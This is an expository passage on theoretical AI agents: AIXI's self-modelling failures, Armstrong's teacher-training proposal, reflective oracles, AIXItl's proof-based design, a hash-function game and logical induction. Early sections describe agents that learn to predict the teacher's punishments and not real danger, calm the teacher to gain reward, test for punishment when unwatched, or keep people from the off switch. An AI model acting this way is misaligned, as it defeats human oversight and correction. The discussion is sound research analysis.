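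Avoiding anvils takes much less than complete self-knowledge, which the specialist is right to say nobody has. A person only has to know that her brain makes her choices. AIXI might need even less, as a commenter on the dialogue suggests. If several AIXItls in a room could read each other's observations and rewards, and an anvil fell on one, the survivors would see its data turn to garbage. If the simplest program for all the data treats every machine alike, each survivor would expect its own data to turn to garbage if an anvil fell on it. The rule "after an anvil comes garbage" doesn't require simulating AIXItl, so it could fit into AIXItl's mixture.

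### Armstrong's proposal

In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, Armstrong changes AIXI's rewards and leaves its hypotheses as they are. A human teacher controls the reward channel and lowers the reward whenever something dangerous comes near the machine, until AIXI becomes good at keeping danger away. If a robot repairs AIXI, the teacher can reward AIXI for leaving the robot intact, improving it or building copies of it. AIXI would then look after its hardware without any hypothesis that the hardware is AIXI.

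Sometimes AIXI can learn from the world without a teacher. Suppose a switch turns AIXI's machine off for an hour. To AIXI, the universe seems to jump forward an hour whenever somebody presses the switch, and a program can easily describe that. If things tend to get worse during the hour when AIXI has no influence, it will try to keep people away from the switch.

For the Heating Up game, Armstrong suggests training AIXI to use subagents, other machines that act in its place. A small, cool subagent could walk up to the box and take one prize. The reward would then depend on an ordinary action, sending the subagent, and AIXItl could learn this like any other rule. This works only if the thermometer is pointed at the subagent, not the machine that sent it. If it is pointed at AIXItl, the teacher could install a button that cuts AIXItl's calculation short and reward AIXItl for pressing it at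 the right moment.

Armstrong doesn't claim that such training would necessarily succeed, and he concedes that the teacher might need to be impossibly intelligent. He argues that AIXI can't learn about itself, "but it can behave as if it did", so we should distrust flat statements about what it would never do.

### What the lessons would teach

In the quiz about 341, two rules agreed on every question the teacher had asked so far. Two rules about danger can agree in the same way. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that "the human senses danger" predicts the rewards better than danger itself does, because people misjudge dangers. An agent that learned this rule could raise its reward by calming the teacher and then doing something lethal.

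Bensinger argues that AIXI will notice that the teacher's hands move towards the button before each punishment. It may then go to the edge of the cliff when nobody is around to find out whether the punishments stop, and they do. AIXI predicts punishments rather than danger, which answers Xia's objection that Solomonoff's method generalises so well that AIXI will recognise a ninth deadly thing after eight. If a threat is so exotic that the teacher wouldn't notice it, AIXI will correctly expect no punishment.

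Learning the teacher's rule instead of the true one did no harm in the quiz, but near a cliff it may destroy the agent the first time the two rules disagree.

An agent can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. Bensinger accepts that punishments could keep AIXI away from cliffs if its job is to cure cancer. But if it has to rescue mountain climbers, it must go to the edge, where a single wrong movement can destroy it. Similarly, an agent that erases its recent memories may also erase what it learned about not erasing them.

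The punishments would also have to be large. If AIXI suspects a great reward at the bottom of the cliff, a few small punishments at the top will not deter it. Bensinger estimates that the expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one bad step can lower the total reward by at most 1, so the teacher would have to convince AIXI that a fall leads to a very long series of zeros. Xia proposes starting AIXI's life in a simulated hell, so that it will fear going back. Bensinger answers that this false belief would either distort AIXI's other predictions or fail once AIXI tested it.

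Another commenter on Armstrong's post objects that training is a roundabout way to change the prior. If the training produces a history $s_0$, the agent afterwards behaves as if it had started with the prior

$$P'(s) = P(s_0 s \mid s_0),$$

where $s$ is what comes after the training. The commenter would rather work out which prior we want and program it in directly.

The formula is correct, but it applies to all Bayesian learning, so it is no reason to give up teaching. A teacher can point out many dangers without being able to define danger or write down a prior that captures it. However, conditioning on a history can't give weight to a hypothesis that had none, so no lesson will lead AIXI to the hypothesis that it is the computer in the corner. Armstrong can accept this limit because he promises only the behaviour.

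Bensinger wants to change the hypotheses themselves. His agent would look for the simplest lawful universe in which data like its own are likely to arise, and would add "bridge hypotheses" that connect its experiences with physical events in that universe. He admits that the proposal is still informal and might have worse flaws than AIXI.

### Putting the agent among its hypotheses

We can't repair AIXI by adding it to its own mixture as one more hypothesis. The addition would change the mixture, the new mixture would lead to different choices, and the added hypothesis would no longer describe the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same circularity for two players who try to model each other. The solution is to use a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents built on it.

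Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015, make such a class possible. A query to the oracle consists of a machine, an input and a number $p$. The machine may also query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that the machine outputs 1 is above $p$, and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

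Random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the machine would then always output 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes or no with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer at that value.

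The oracle assigns a fixed probability to the output 1 even for machines that never output anything, so it doesn't reveal whether a machine halts.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let $V_L$ and $V_R$, both between 0 and 1, be the expected rewards for going left and right. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(V_L - V_R)$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If $V_L = 0.7$ and $V_R = 0.4$, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent goes left. If $V_L = V_R$, the answer may be random, but both actions are then equally good.

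The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is a machine with access to the oracle. Its hypotheses therefore include a world that contains it, so the standard convergence theorem covers that world. If AIXI's hypotheses could consult a halting oracle instead, they would not include such a world, because AIXI's own choices would be harder to compute than anything in its mixture.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that one of the reflective oracles is limit computable. An ordinary computer with a source of random bits can therefore approximate reflective AIXI with guesses that eventually stop changing, though there is no general way to tell when they have. Researchers have shown this for the original AIXI only if the agent is allowed to choose actions slightly worse than the best one.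 This matters because the oracle is supposed to describe agents that are part of the world, and a theory of such agents would be of little use if nothing in the world could even approximate one.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Several variants of AIXI predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The main difficulty for one of them, joint AIXI, is that its actions come from a process outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective oracles remove this difficulty. Another variant, Self-AIXI, has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. It looks only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that.

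The most extreme model, from Orseau and Ring, treats the agent as only a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This seems to cover every way the world could affect an agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. With a reflective oracle, a universe made up of such an agent and a computable environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, so the agent eventually predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. In some hypotheses, the universe stops before the agent's next action. But like AIXI, the agent would need evidence before it gave much probability to the universe stopping after an anvil falls on it.

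The paper also constructs a new oracle, which answers questions about the predictor's own forecasts. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no weight to computations that never finish, which brings it closer to Solomonoff's original method. But all agents that use it must share the same prior and can ask only a limited number of questions before each action.

Embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world, so they play differently against copies of themselves than agents that treat a copy's choice as fixed. Suppose two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed gains 1 by defecting, whatever the copy does. But deterministic copies with the same history always make the same choice, so they either both get 2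 or both get 1. The embedded agent cooperates because, in the universes where it cooperates, its copy probably does too.

Ordinary AIXI might also learn to cooperate if the game is repeated. "The other player does whatever I do" is a very short program, and it would predict every round correctly. AIXI would then make the right choice, even though it would be wrong to treat its twin as copying it. However, it might never learn to cooperate if it began by defecting and settled for a reward of 1.

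Treating actions as evidence can also make the dogmatic traps worse. An embedded agent may believe that merely departing from its habits would show that it lives in a bad universe, and so never depart from them. The paper proves that such beliefs exist for any deterministic policy and environment.

None of these agents would do better with the thermometer, because in all these theories consulting the oracle takes no time and produces no heat. Wyeth and Hutter regard the unlimited computation as the serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and leave open how the agent would treat improvements to itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also lists safe self-modification as an unsolved problem. It adds that any practical approximation will probably not be among its own hypotheses, and that agents can predict one another consistently only if they all use the same oracle.

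### Which of these tasks meet the test

The box with the thermometer is a physically realisable task that a human can learn but AIXItl never will, as long as AIXItl itself is in front of the box and has no way to stop its calculation. A person would soon learn to take a single prize. Telling AIXItl that it was overheating wouldn't help, because it still couldn't cool down. A simple machine that always takes one prize would win without knowing anything, so AIXItl's failure doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. The game doesn't test idealised AIXI, since no physical machine can run its formula.

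Protecting one's own hardware is also a realistic task, and roofers and climbers get paid for work that requires it. They don't learn it through unlimited practice, though. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue writes that his children would long since have been maimed or killed by such mistakes if their parents hadn't watched over them. AIXI can also learn from warnings and near misses, because a program can describe how they relate to the agent's actions and rewards. When there is no warning at all, people die too. People are born with some useful fears, but this is the same kind of head start that an experienced driver has over AIXI, and it has little bearing on mathematics.

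The game against a twin can be set up for programs but not for people, because nobody can copy a person. Much the same is true of a task in which a payer reads the solver's program and pays only if the program commits the solver to a trade. AIXItl can't rewrite its own program to satisfy such a payer, and a person can't rewrite her brain, though she can sign a contract.

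## Logical uncertainty and the agent with limited time

In the example of the box with the thermometer, AIXItl lost reward because its calculations produced heat. Even if computers gave off no heat, limited time would still be a handicap, because an agent that has to act before it finishes calculating may not know a logical fact that affects its reward.

### A coin and a digit of π

If somebody tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, unlimited computing power would not help anyone name the side facing up, because they would need to observe the coin. By contrast, the definition of π already determines its digit at position $10^{100}$, so nobody needs to observe anything, but no computer could finish the calculation.

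A reasoner is *logically uncertain* about a statement if what it knows determines whether the statement is true, but the reasoner has not worked out the answer or cannot. The online encyclopedia entry *Logical Uncertainty* describes this as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs, or about computations.

It seems natural to use probabilities here too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* recommends a probability of roughly 10% that the digit of π at position $10^{100}$ is a 7. Someone who bet on thousands of distant digits at these odds would roughly break even, provided those digits are as evenly spread as the ones already calculated. But the digit differs from the coin, which could have landed on either side, because the definition of π rules out nine of the ten candidates.

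The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that lose in every possible state of the world. A bet on the wrong digit of π loses in every possible state, so the argument seems to require certainty about the right one. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1967 that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit would then have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking quoted this objection in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reissued 2012) and responded by making the theory's demands depend on what the person already knows.

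The philosopher Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, showed that the problem also affects ordinary science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by pointing out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so observing it could no longer raise anyone's confidence in the theory. According to Garber, Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory implied the oddity. A logically omniscient reasoner could never make that discovery. Garber found it absurd that, under Bayesian theory, a reasoner may be ignorant of the number of books in the Library of Congress but not of the smallest prime above one million.

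Garber's remedy is a small language made for the problem, in which "the theory implies the observation" counts as a single sentence without internal structure. Suppose Einstein gave his theory a probability of 20%, and thought the calculation for Mercury was three times as likely to succeed if the theory was true than if it was false. His odds were 1 to 4 before the calculation and 3 to 4 after it succeeded, or about 43%. Garber proved that such sentences can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 even if the reasoner must follow the rule that whatever a true statement implies is also true. The proof does not specify which probabilities to choose.

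### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXI needs none of this, since it finishes every calculation. Hutter designed AIXItl as a version that an ordinary computer could run in principle. He first considered restricting the environments in the mixture to programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Such an agent still has to search through all possible futures, and it is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses. In chess, it would be sure to beat only players that use brute-force search within time $t$, and Hutter notes that these play very poorly.

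In the final design, the limits apply to the policies instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history $h$, proposes an action and claims a certain amount of future reward, $w_p(h)$. Hutter admits a program $p$ only if there is a proof that it never overrates itself:

$$w_p(h) \;\leq\; V^{p}_{M}(h) \quad\text{for every possible history } h.$$

Here $V^p_M(h)$ is the reward that AIXI's full mixture, with no limit on the environments, would predict if $p$ chose all further actions. A candidate can find a lower bound on it by running some environment programs and adding up the rewards from those that match the history. The programs it hasn't run can only add to the total, because rewards are never negative. Hutter doesn't divide by the total weight of the matching programs, since this wouldn't affect the ranking of the candidates.

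AIXItl then works as follows:

1. The designer fixes $l$, $t$ and a maximum length for proofs.
2. Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every string of the maximum proof length. It keeps each program of at most $l$ bits for which one of the strings proves that the program never overrates itself.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history for at most $t$ steps each. If a program doesn't finish in time, its claim counts as zero.
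4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

Suppose only three programs remain. The first outputs "left" with a claimed reward of 0.3, and the second outputs "right" with a claimed reward of 0.5. The third also outputs "left" and would in fact earn 0.9, but it can establish only 0.2. AIXItl goes right because it compares only the programs' proved claims, regardless of how likely the third program is to be the best.

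Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. With $l = 100$ and $t$ equal to one million, that is about $10^{36}$ steps, or about 40 billion years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second. Preparing the list of programs takes even longer if proofs can be 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, because there are about $10^{301}$ strings of that length. Genewein and colleagues still describe the algorithms that approach AIXI as impractical.

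Hutter's theorem about AIXItl states that no program within the limits claims more reward than AIXItl does, provided a short enough proof shows that the program never overrates itself. The theorem compares claims, not the rewards the programs would earn. Hutter acknowledges that a program may act well but be unable to justify its actions in time, or that the proof may be very long or not exist. He sees a resemblance between AIXItl and human deliberation, in which people think of several responses and estimate the consequences of each, although people don't have to prove their estimates.

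All these gaps should shrink as the limits grow. Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense". The qualification matters because Leike and Hutter later showed that no computation settles on AIXI's exact choices in every case. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXItl provably converges under suitable conditions, and that the result depends on the strength of the proof system.

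### The hash game

An undated forum post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a game in which the need for proof might do lasting damage to an agent's performance. In each round, a screen shows a random-looking 512-bit string $h$, and the player presses a button marked 0 or 1. The screen then shows a 256-bit string $s$ for which SHA-512$(s) = h$, and the player gets a dollar for pressing 1 and nothing for pressing 0.

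SHA-512 is a standard hash function. No publicly known method of finding $s$ from $h$ is much faster than trying all $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) inputs. There are $2^{512}$ possible strings $h$, so at most one in $2^{256}$ has a matching input.

A person would ignore the strings and press 1 every time.

AIXI should also do well. An environment program that contains the code for SHA-512 needs only 256 random bits per round, because it computes $h$ from $s$. A program that treats both strings as noise needs 768 bits. The total number of bits saved soon exceeds the length of the code, so programs with the hash function come to dominate the mixture. When a new $h$ appears, AIXI can try all $2^{256}$ inputs and find the one that matches. The new round then looks just like the earlier ones, in which button 1 gave the reward.

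The game's inventor acknowledges having no proof that AIXI plays this way. On-policy convergence gives part of a proof. If AIXI pressed only button 0 from some round on, its estimate of its future reward would approach zero, but its estimate for pressing button 1 would stay above some positive value because of the true environment's share of the mixture. So, with probability one, AIXI keeps returning to button 1.

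This doesn't guarantee that AIXI presses 1 in every round. A dogmatic prior could make it press 1 only in every other round, which would earn it half the money.

### Why each new string looks like an exception

In round $n$, a candidate program in AIXItl has seen the hash $h_n$ but not the string $s_n$. Ideally, it would count the environments in which $h_n$ is the hash of some input, since these hold nearly all the weight. But it must not overestimate its own value on any possible history, including those in which $h_n$ has no matching input. It can therefore count the environments with a matching input only if it finds $s_n$ or proves that $s_n$ exists, and it has no time to search.

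The remaining environments are those in which the strings were hashes in all earlier rounds but $h_n$ consists of 512 arbitrary bits. A candidate can easily verify that such an environment matches the history. In some of these environments button 1 still gives the reward in round $n$, and in others the buttons have switched roles. These environments need 256 more bits for the string than an environment that computes $h_n$ from $s_n$, and a few more to specify the round in which the exception occurs. AIXItl's choice therefore depends on less than one part in $10^{77}$ of the weight that AIXI would consider.

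Suppose that, on the chosen universal machine, the shortest program in which the buttons switch roles is 3 bits shorter than the shortest one in which they don't. The odds are then 8 to 1 that button 0 gives the reward, so AIXItl presses 0 and gets nothing. The screen then shows $s_n$, which confirms that round $n$ was an ordinary round. But in round $n+1$ the same two programs, with $n+1$ in place of $n$, again give odds of 8 to 1. The wrong program in the hash game only ever needs one exception, whereas in the quiz about primes each correction added an exception to the wrong rule until it was longer than the right one.

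A player that could assign probabilities to unproved statements would avoid this. After a thousand rounds in which every string turned out to be a hash, the player would be almost certain that the next one was too. Garber's method allows such a belief, but AIXItl cannot use it.

### Does the hash matter?

A commenter on the post objected that the relation between $h$ and $s$ has nothing to do with the relation between the button and the money. The commenter argued that if AIXItl failed at this game, it would also fail if both strings were pure noise.

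The game's inventor replied with a thought experiment in which a reliable test shows that the latest string isn't a hash. The player would then know that the game had changed and might reconsider the strategy. AIXItl treats its failure to prove that the string is a hash as if it were a test result showing that it isn't.

Counting bits suggests that each of them is partly right. If both strings were noise, the rule "button 1 gives the reward" would describe every round without mentioning any round number. A rival rule that made an exception for round $n$ would have to specify $n$. After a million rounds that takes about 20 bits, which reduces the rival's weight by a factor of about a million. AIXItl would therefore become increasingly confident in button 1. In the hash game, every environment that it can verify already specifies $n$ to explain the odd string, so switching the buttons in the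 same round takes only a fixed number of extra bits. That number doesn't grow with experience, so the two games are not equivalent.

But AIXItl loses money only if the switch makes the program shorter. In an ordinary programming language, reversing a rule takes more code than leaving it alone, so AIXItl would press 1. If button 0 had paid in all the earlier rounds, it would press 0, so it does learn from experience which button pays. The post says only that the switched version may be shorter in the language used for the prior. Its title therefore claims more than its argument supports. The argument does make it plausible that AIXItl's confidence stops growing, and that with an unlucky choice of language it would press the wrong button forever.

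### Candidates that guess

The argument also has a gap, because AIXItl runs so many programs that some contain the answer by luck. For every 256-bit string $s$, some program has $s$ written into it. The program hashes $s$ and compares the result with $h_n$. If they match, it proposes button 1 and claims the reward from the environments that use the hash function. Otherwise, it claims no reward. Such a program never claims more reward than it would get, which should be easy to prove because the program checks its own guess.

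In every round, one of these $2^{256}$ programs contains the right string. Its claim is far higher than any claim based on an exception, so AIXItl follows it and presses 1. The game as described can therefore fool AIXItl only if $l$ is too small for a program containing the checking code and 256 more bits, or if the limit on proofs is too tight.

The organiser can close the gap with a hash function whose inputs are much longer than $l$ bits. No candidate could then contain a whole input, and $t$ steps would be too few to search for the missing part. The game would remain as easy for a person as before.

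The commenter suspected that one could also make the hash matter for the reward, and a small rule change does this. In the first thousand rounds, half the strings are hashes and half are random junk. Pressing button 1 earns the reward if the string is a hash, and pressing button 0 earns it if the string is junk. After each press, the screen shows the matching input or "none". From round 1,001 on, every string is a hash. A person can only guess at first, but will soon notice that the junk has stopped and press 1 from then on.

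AIXItl can't verify that the latest string is a hash. In the shortest environments it can verify, the string probably counts as more junk, so button 0 gives the reward. If so, AIXItl presses 0 in every round, however long the run of hashes gets. This version doesn't need a strange programming language, but it still depends on an estimate of which programs are shortest. Nobody has proved that AIXItl fails at either version.

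### Katayama's agents without proofs

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, takes a different approach that doesn't require proofs. His agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), describes environments with programs of any length, written in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. UCAI calculates the expected reward of each action digit by digit. Long programs have so little weight that the leading digits become final after a finite number of programs, so UCAI can stop as soon as one action is clearly ahead.

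Exact ties between actions remain a problem for UCAI, as they are for AIXI. Katayama changes each program's prior weight by a tiny random amount, which makes ties practically impossible. He proves that UCAI then decides after finitely many steps with probability one.

Katayama's comparison with AIXItl needs some caution because he describes AIXItl as an agent with limits on its environments, which fits the design Hutter discarded better than the final one.

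Given enough time, UCAI should play the hash game about as well as AIXI, because its sum includes the program that contains the right $s_n$ and UCAI doesn't have to prove anything about that program in advance. But it has to find programs that match the whole history. After ten rounds, such a program contains at least 2,560 bits of random data, so UCAI would have to search roughly $2^{2560}$ programs (about $10^{770}$).

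Katayama suggests that, if there is a deadline, UCAI use the digits it has calculated so far and choose at random between actions that are still tied. After ten rounds, the expected rewards of both buttons would begin with more than 2,500 zeros, because UCAI, like AIXItl, doesn't divide by the total weight of the matching programs. With any realistic deadline, the two buttons would therefore be tied, and UCAI would earn half the money on average. Katayama argues that UCAI saves time by skipping long programs once shorter ones have settled the choice, but no short program matches the history in this game, so UCAI can't skip the long ones.

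UCAI would fail in the same way if the screen showed coin flips, so its failure has little to do with hashes. UCAI shows that a computable agent with no time limit can do without proofs, but not how an agent should act before it has finished a calculation.

### Is this the task?

The hash game can be run in the real world. The organiser needs only a laptop and some money, and can choose each $s$ at random before computing $h$. A person learns the game in a few rounds. The version with long inputs and a junk phase is therefore a serious candidate for a task that people can learn and AIXItl can't, however long it practises.

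The game is no obstacle for AIXI itself, at least with a sensible universal machine. The organiser can defeat any given AIXItl by choosing longer inputs, but for any fixed input length, an AIXItl with large enough limits would find the answer. An AIXItl whose candidates can contain a hash function could not physically exist either. If the hash function's code took 4,000 bits, the agent would have to run about $10^{1204}$ candidates in every round.

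The person's advantage also has little to do with mathematics. She knows no more than AIXItl about whether the latest string has a matching input, and she may never have heard of hash functions. A program of a few lines would do as well as she does if it tried both buttons a few times, then kept pressing whichever had produced a reward most often in the last hundred rounds. That program is short and fast enough to be one of AIXItl's candidates, but AIXItl won't follow it because the program can't prove that its next choice will be rewarded.

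## Logical induction: learning mathematics without reward

AIXItl may lose money in the hash game because it can't use a mathematical claim that it hasn't proved. Garber's method allows probabilities for such claims but doesn't determine their values. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that calculates such probabilities. Its only input is a slowly growing list of theorems, and it receives no reward. Unlike AIXI's formula, it assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as "341 is composite".

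### Sentences as shares

The probabilities work like prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. $P_n(\phi)$ is the price of the sentence $\phi$ on day $n$.

The theorems come from a separate process, such as a computer that searches for proofs. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, the list on day $n$ contains every theorem that has a proof of at most $n$ characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem whose shortest proof has 5,000 characters first appears on day 5,000.

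A *trader* is a program that produces a trading rule for each day. The rule sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell at any given prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write the rule for day $n$ grows no faster than some power of $n$, such as $n^3$. A trader can sell shares it doesn't own. For each such share, it receives the price at once and owes a dollar if the sentence is true.

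Many sentences remain unsettled for a long time, so a trader's shares are valued in every *plausible world*. A plausible world is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, its losses have a fixed limit but its gains do not. A computable market that no efficient trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

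Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day pays 50 cents for each, and once the theorem is on the list, every share is worth a dollar. The trader's gains grow without limit, so this market isn't a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. If the list contains the theorems of set theory, neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation will ever appear on it. If the hypothesis costs 20 cents and its negation 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for 5 dollars. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth 10 dollars in total.

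The criterion weakens the traditional demand that nobody should be able to make a sure profit by betting against a rational person, a demand Savage objected to. Garrabrant and colleagues count only bets that a trader can find efficiently, and they allow the reasoner to lose any finite amount.

The algorithm simulates the traders and their dollars. It works out their gains from the list of theorems, which a computer can produce without observing its surroundings.

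The sentences can also concern what a program will do. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the example of an agent dealing with an unfamiliar program. The agent could use the price of the sentence "this program will cooperate" while it is still looking for a proof of it.

### How the algorithm sets prices

To satisfy the criterion, the algorithm has to withstand infinitely many traders. Each day it combines more of them into one large trader, then looks for prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing:

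1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all efficient traders. (To make the list, one pairs every program with every suitable time limit and cuts the program off when its time runs out.)
2. For each trader and each budget of $b$ whole dollars, it scales the trades down so that the trader can't lose more than $b$ dollars in any plausible world.
3. It adds up all the scaled trades, giving trader number $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$.
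4. It searches for prices at which the combined trades gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Suitable prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point in place. The map raises each price by the number of shares the large trader would buy at the current prices and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between zero and a dollar. If the map leaves the prices unchanged, the large trader buys only shares priced at a dollar and sells only shares priced at zero, and neither trade can make a profit.

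Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence, with price $p$. The first trader has weight 1/2 and would buy $0.9-p$ shares, and the second has weight 1/4 and would buy $0.3-p$ shares, where a negative number means selling. Their combined order is

$$\tfrac12(0.9-p)+\tfrac14(0.3-p) = 0.525-0.75p,$$

which is zero at $p = 0.7$. At 70 cents, the first trader buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth, so together they gain nothing, whether or not the sentence is true.

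Over all days, the large trader gains less than $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots = 1$ dollar. If an individual trader exploited the market, its losses would have a limit, so some budget would be large enough never to restrict it. With that budget, it would contribute a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains to the large trader, while all the others together could lose at most 2 dollars. The large trader's gains would then be unlimited too, contradicting the 1 dollar bound.

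The weights resemble those in Solomonoff's mixture, but the traders don't have to predict anything. A trader can compare $\phi$ with "not not $\phi$", buy the cheaper one and sell the other. This will improve the prices even if the trader contains no information about what $\phi$ means.

The fixed point argument works only if each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Some sentences amount to "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader bought such a sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, the algorithm would have no stable price to choose. A continuous trader buys less as the price approaches 50 cents, so it stops at some price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether they will be above or below it. A reflective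 oracle avoids a similar paradox by giving random answers.

### Patterns among theorems

A program could eventually give every theorem a probability of one just by waiting for the proofs. A logical inductor often doesn't have to wait. Take any sequence of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. By Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on *provability induction*,

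$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

and if the sentences are refutable instead, the prices go to zero.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general, and its running time grows enormously with the input. Let sentence $n$ state that the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. Sentence $n$ is quick to write down, and running the program on input $n$ until it halts proves it. The price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ approaches a dollar, even if the proof doesn't appear on the list until day $2^n$ or much later. Otherwise, a trader could wait until the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ was below 90 cents, buy a share, hold it until the proof appeared, and repeat. The trader would never have more than a dollar at stake, and would gain at least 10 cents each time.

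The algorithm's running time is a computable function of $n$, and provability induction has no limit on how slow the program may be, so it also covers programs that the algorithm has no time to run by day $n$. The head start therefore can't be explained just by the fact that the algorithm does far more work each day than the process that lists the theorems, and could perhaps have found the proofs itself.

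If a fast program chose the strings in the hash game, the statements "string $n$ has a matching input" would form a sequence of this kind. A logical inductor would eventually give each new statement a probability close to 1, which AIXItl cannot do.

Similar results hold for the halting problem. If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the day-$n$ price of "program $n$ halts" approaches a dollar. If it lists programs that all run forever, the price of "program $n$ halts within $f(n)$ steps" approaches zero for every computable function $f$, even if the axioms can't prove that any of them runs forever. $M$ learned about halting from a screen that no known physical process could run, whereas the logical inductor needs only a list of theorems. But these results cover only lists in which all the programs halt or none do, while $M$ could handle any mixture.

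### Late digits of π

Many sequences of sentences contain both true and false ones, with no quick way to tell them apart. For example, let sentence $n$ state that the digit of π at position $10^n$ is a 7. (Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow far faster.) Each sentence is easy to write down, but we assume that no efficient method can predict which are true better than guessing.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a sequence as *pseudorandom* with frequency $p$ if the share of true sentences approaches $p$ in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make. The rule may depend continuously on the market prices, and it may select sentences partially by giving them weights between 0 and 1. For every pseudorandom sequence of sentences that the axioms settle and a program can efficiently write down,

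$$P_n(\phi_n) \to p \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

If the sentences about π are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ therefore approaches 10 cents. If it kept dropping to 6 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy shares at that price. Its purchases would be an efficient selection, so about one share in ten would pay a dollar, and the trader would gain 4 cents per share on average. If the price kept rising to 15 cents, a trader could sell and gain 5 cents per share on average. To limit its losses, the trader keeps at most one unsettled share at a time.

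Sentence 100 concerns the digit at position $10^{100}$, the example that MIRI's post used. The theorem doesn't determine this sentence's price on any particular day, because it covers only what happens as $n$ grows. For large enough $n$, sentence $n$ costs about 10 cents on day $n$, long before anybody could compute the digit. Once a proof reveals the digit, the price moves to a dollar if the digit is a 7 and to zero if it isn't.

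Another theorem implies that the prices of the ten possible digits approach a total of one dollar, since exactly one of them is right. If the list of theorems showed that a digit was odd, the prices of the five even digits would drop to zero. Each odd digit would then cost about 20 cents if there were no reason to favour one over another.

*Preemptive learning* leads to the same price in a different way. For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

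$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi_n) = \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\sup_{m\ge n} P_m(\phi_n).$$

The left side is the highest level that the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small amount. The right side is the corresponding level for the highest price that sentence $n$ reaches on day $n$ or later. If every sentence $n$ reaches a price of at least 80 cents on day $n$ or later, then for large $n$ its price on day $n$ is already close to 80 cents or higher, because otherwise traders could buy early and sell at a profit. A matching formula relates the lowest level that the day-$n$ prices eventually stay below, again give or take an arbitrarily small amount, to the lowest prices that the sentences reach on day $n$ or later.

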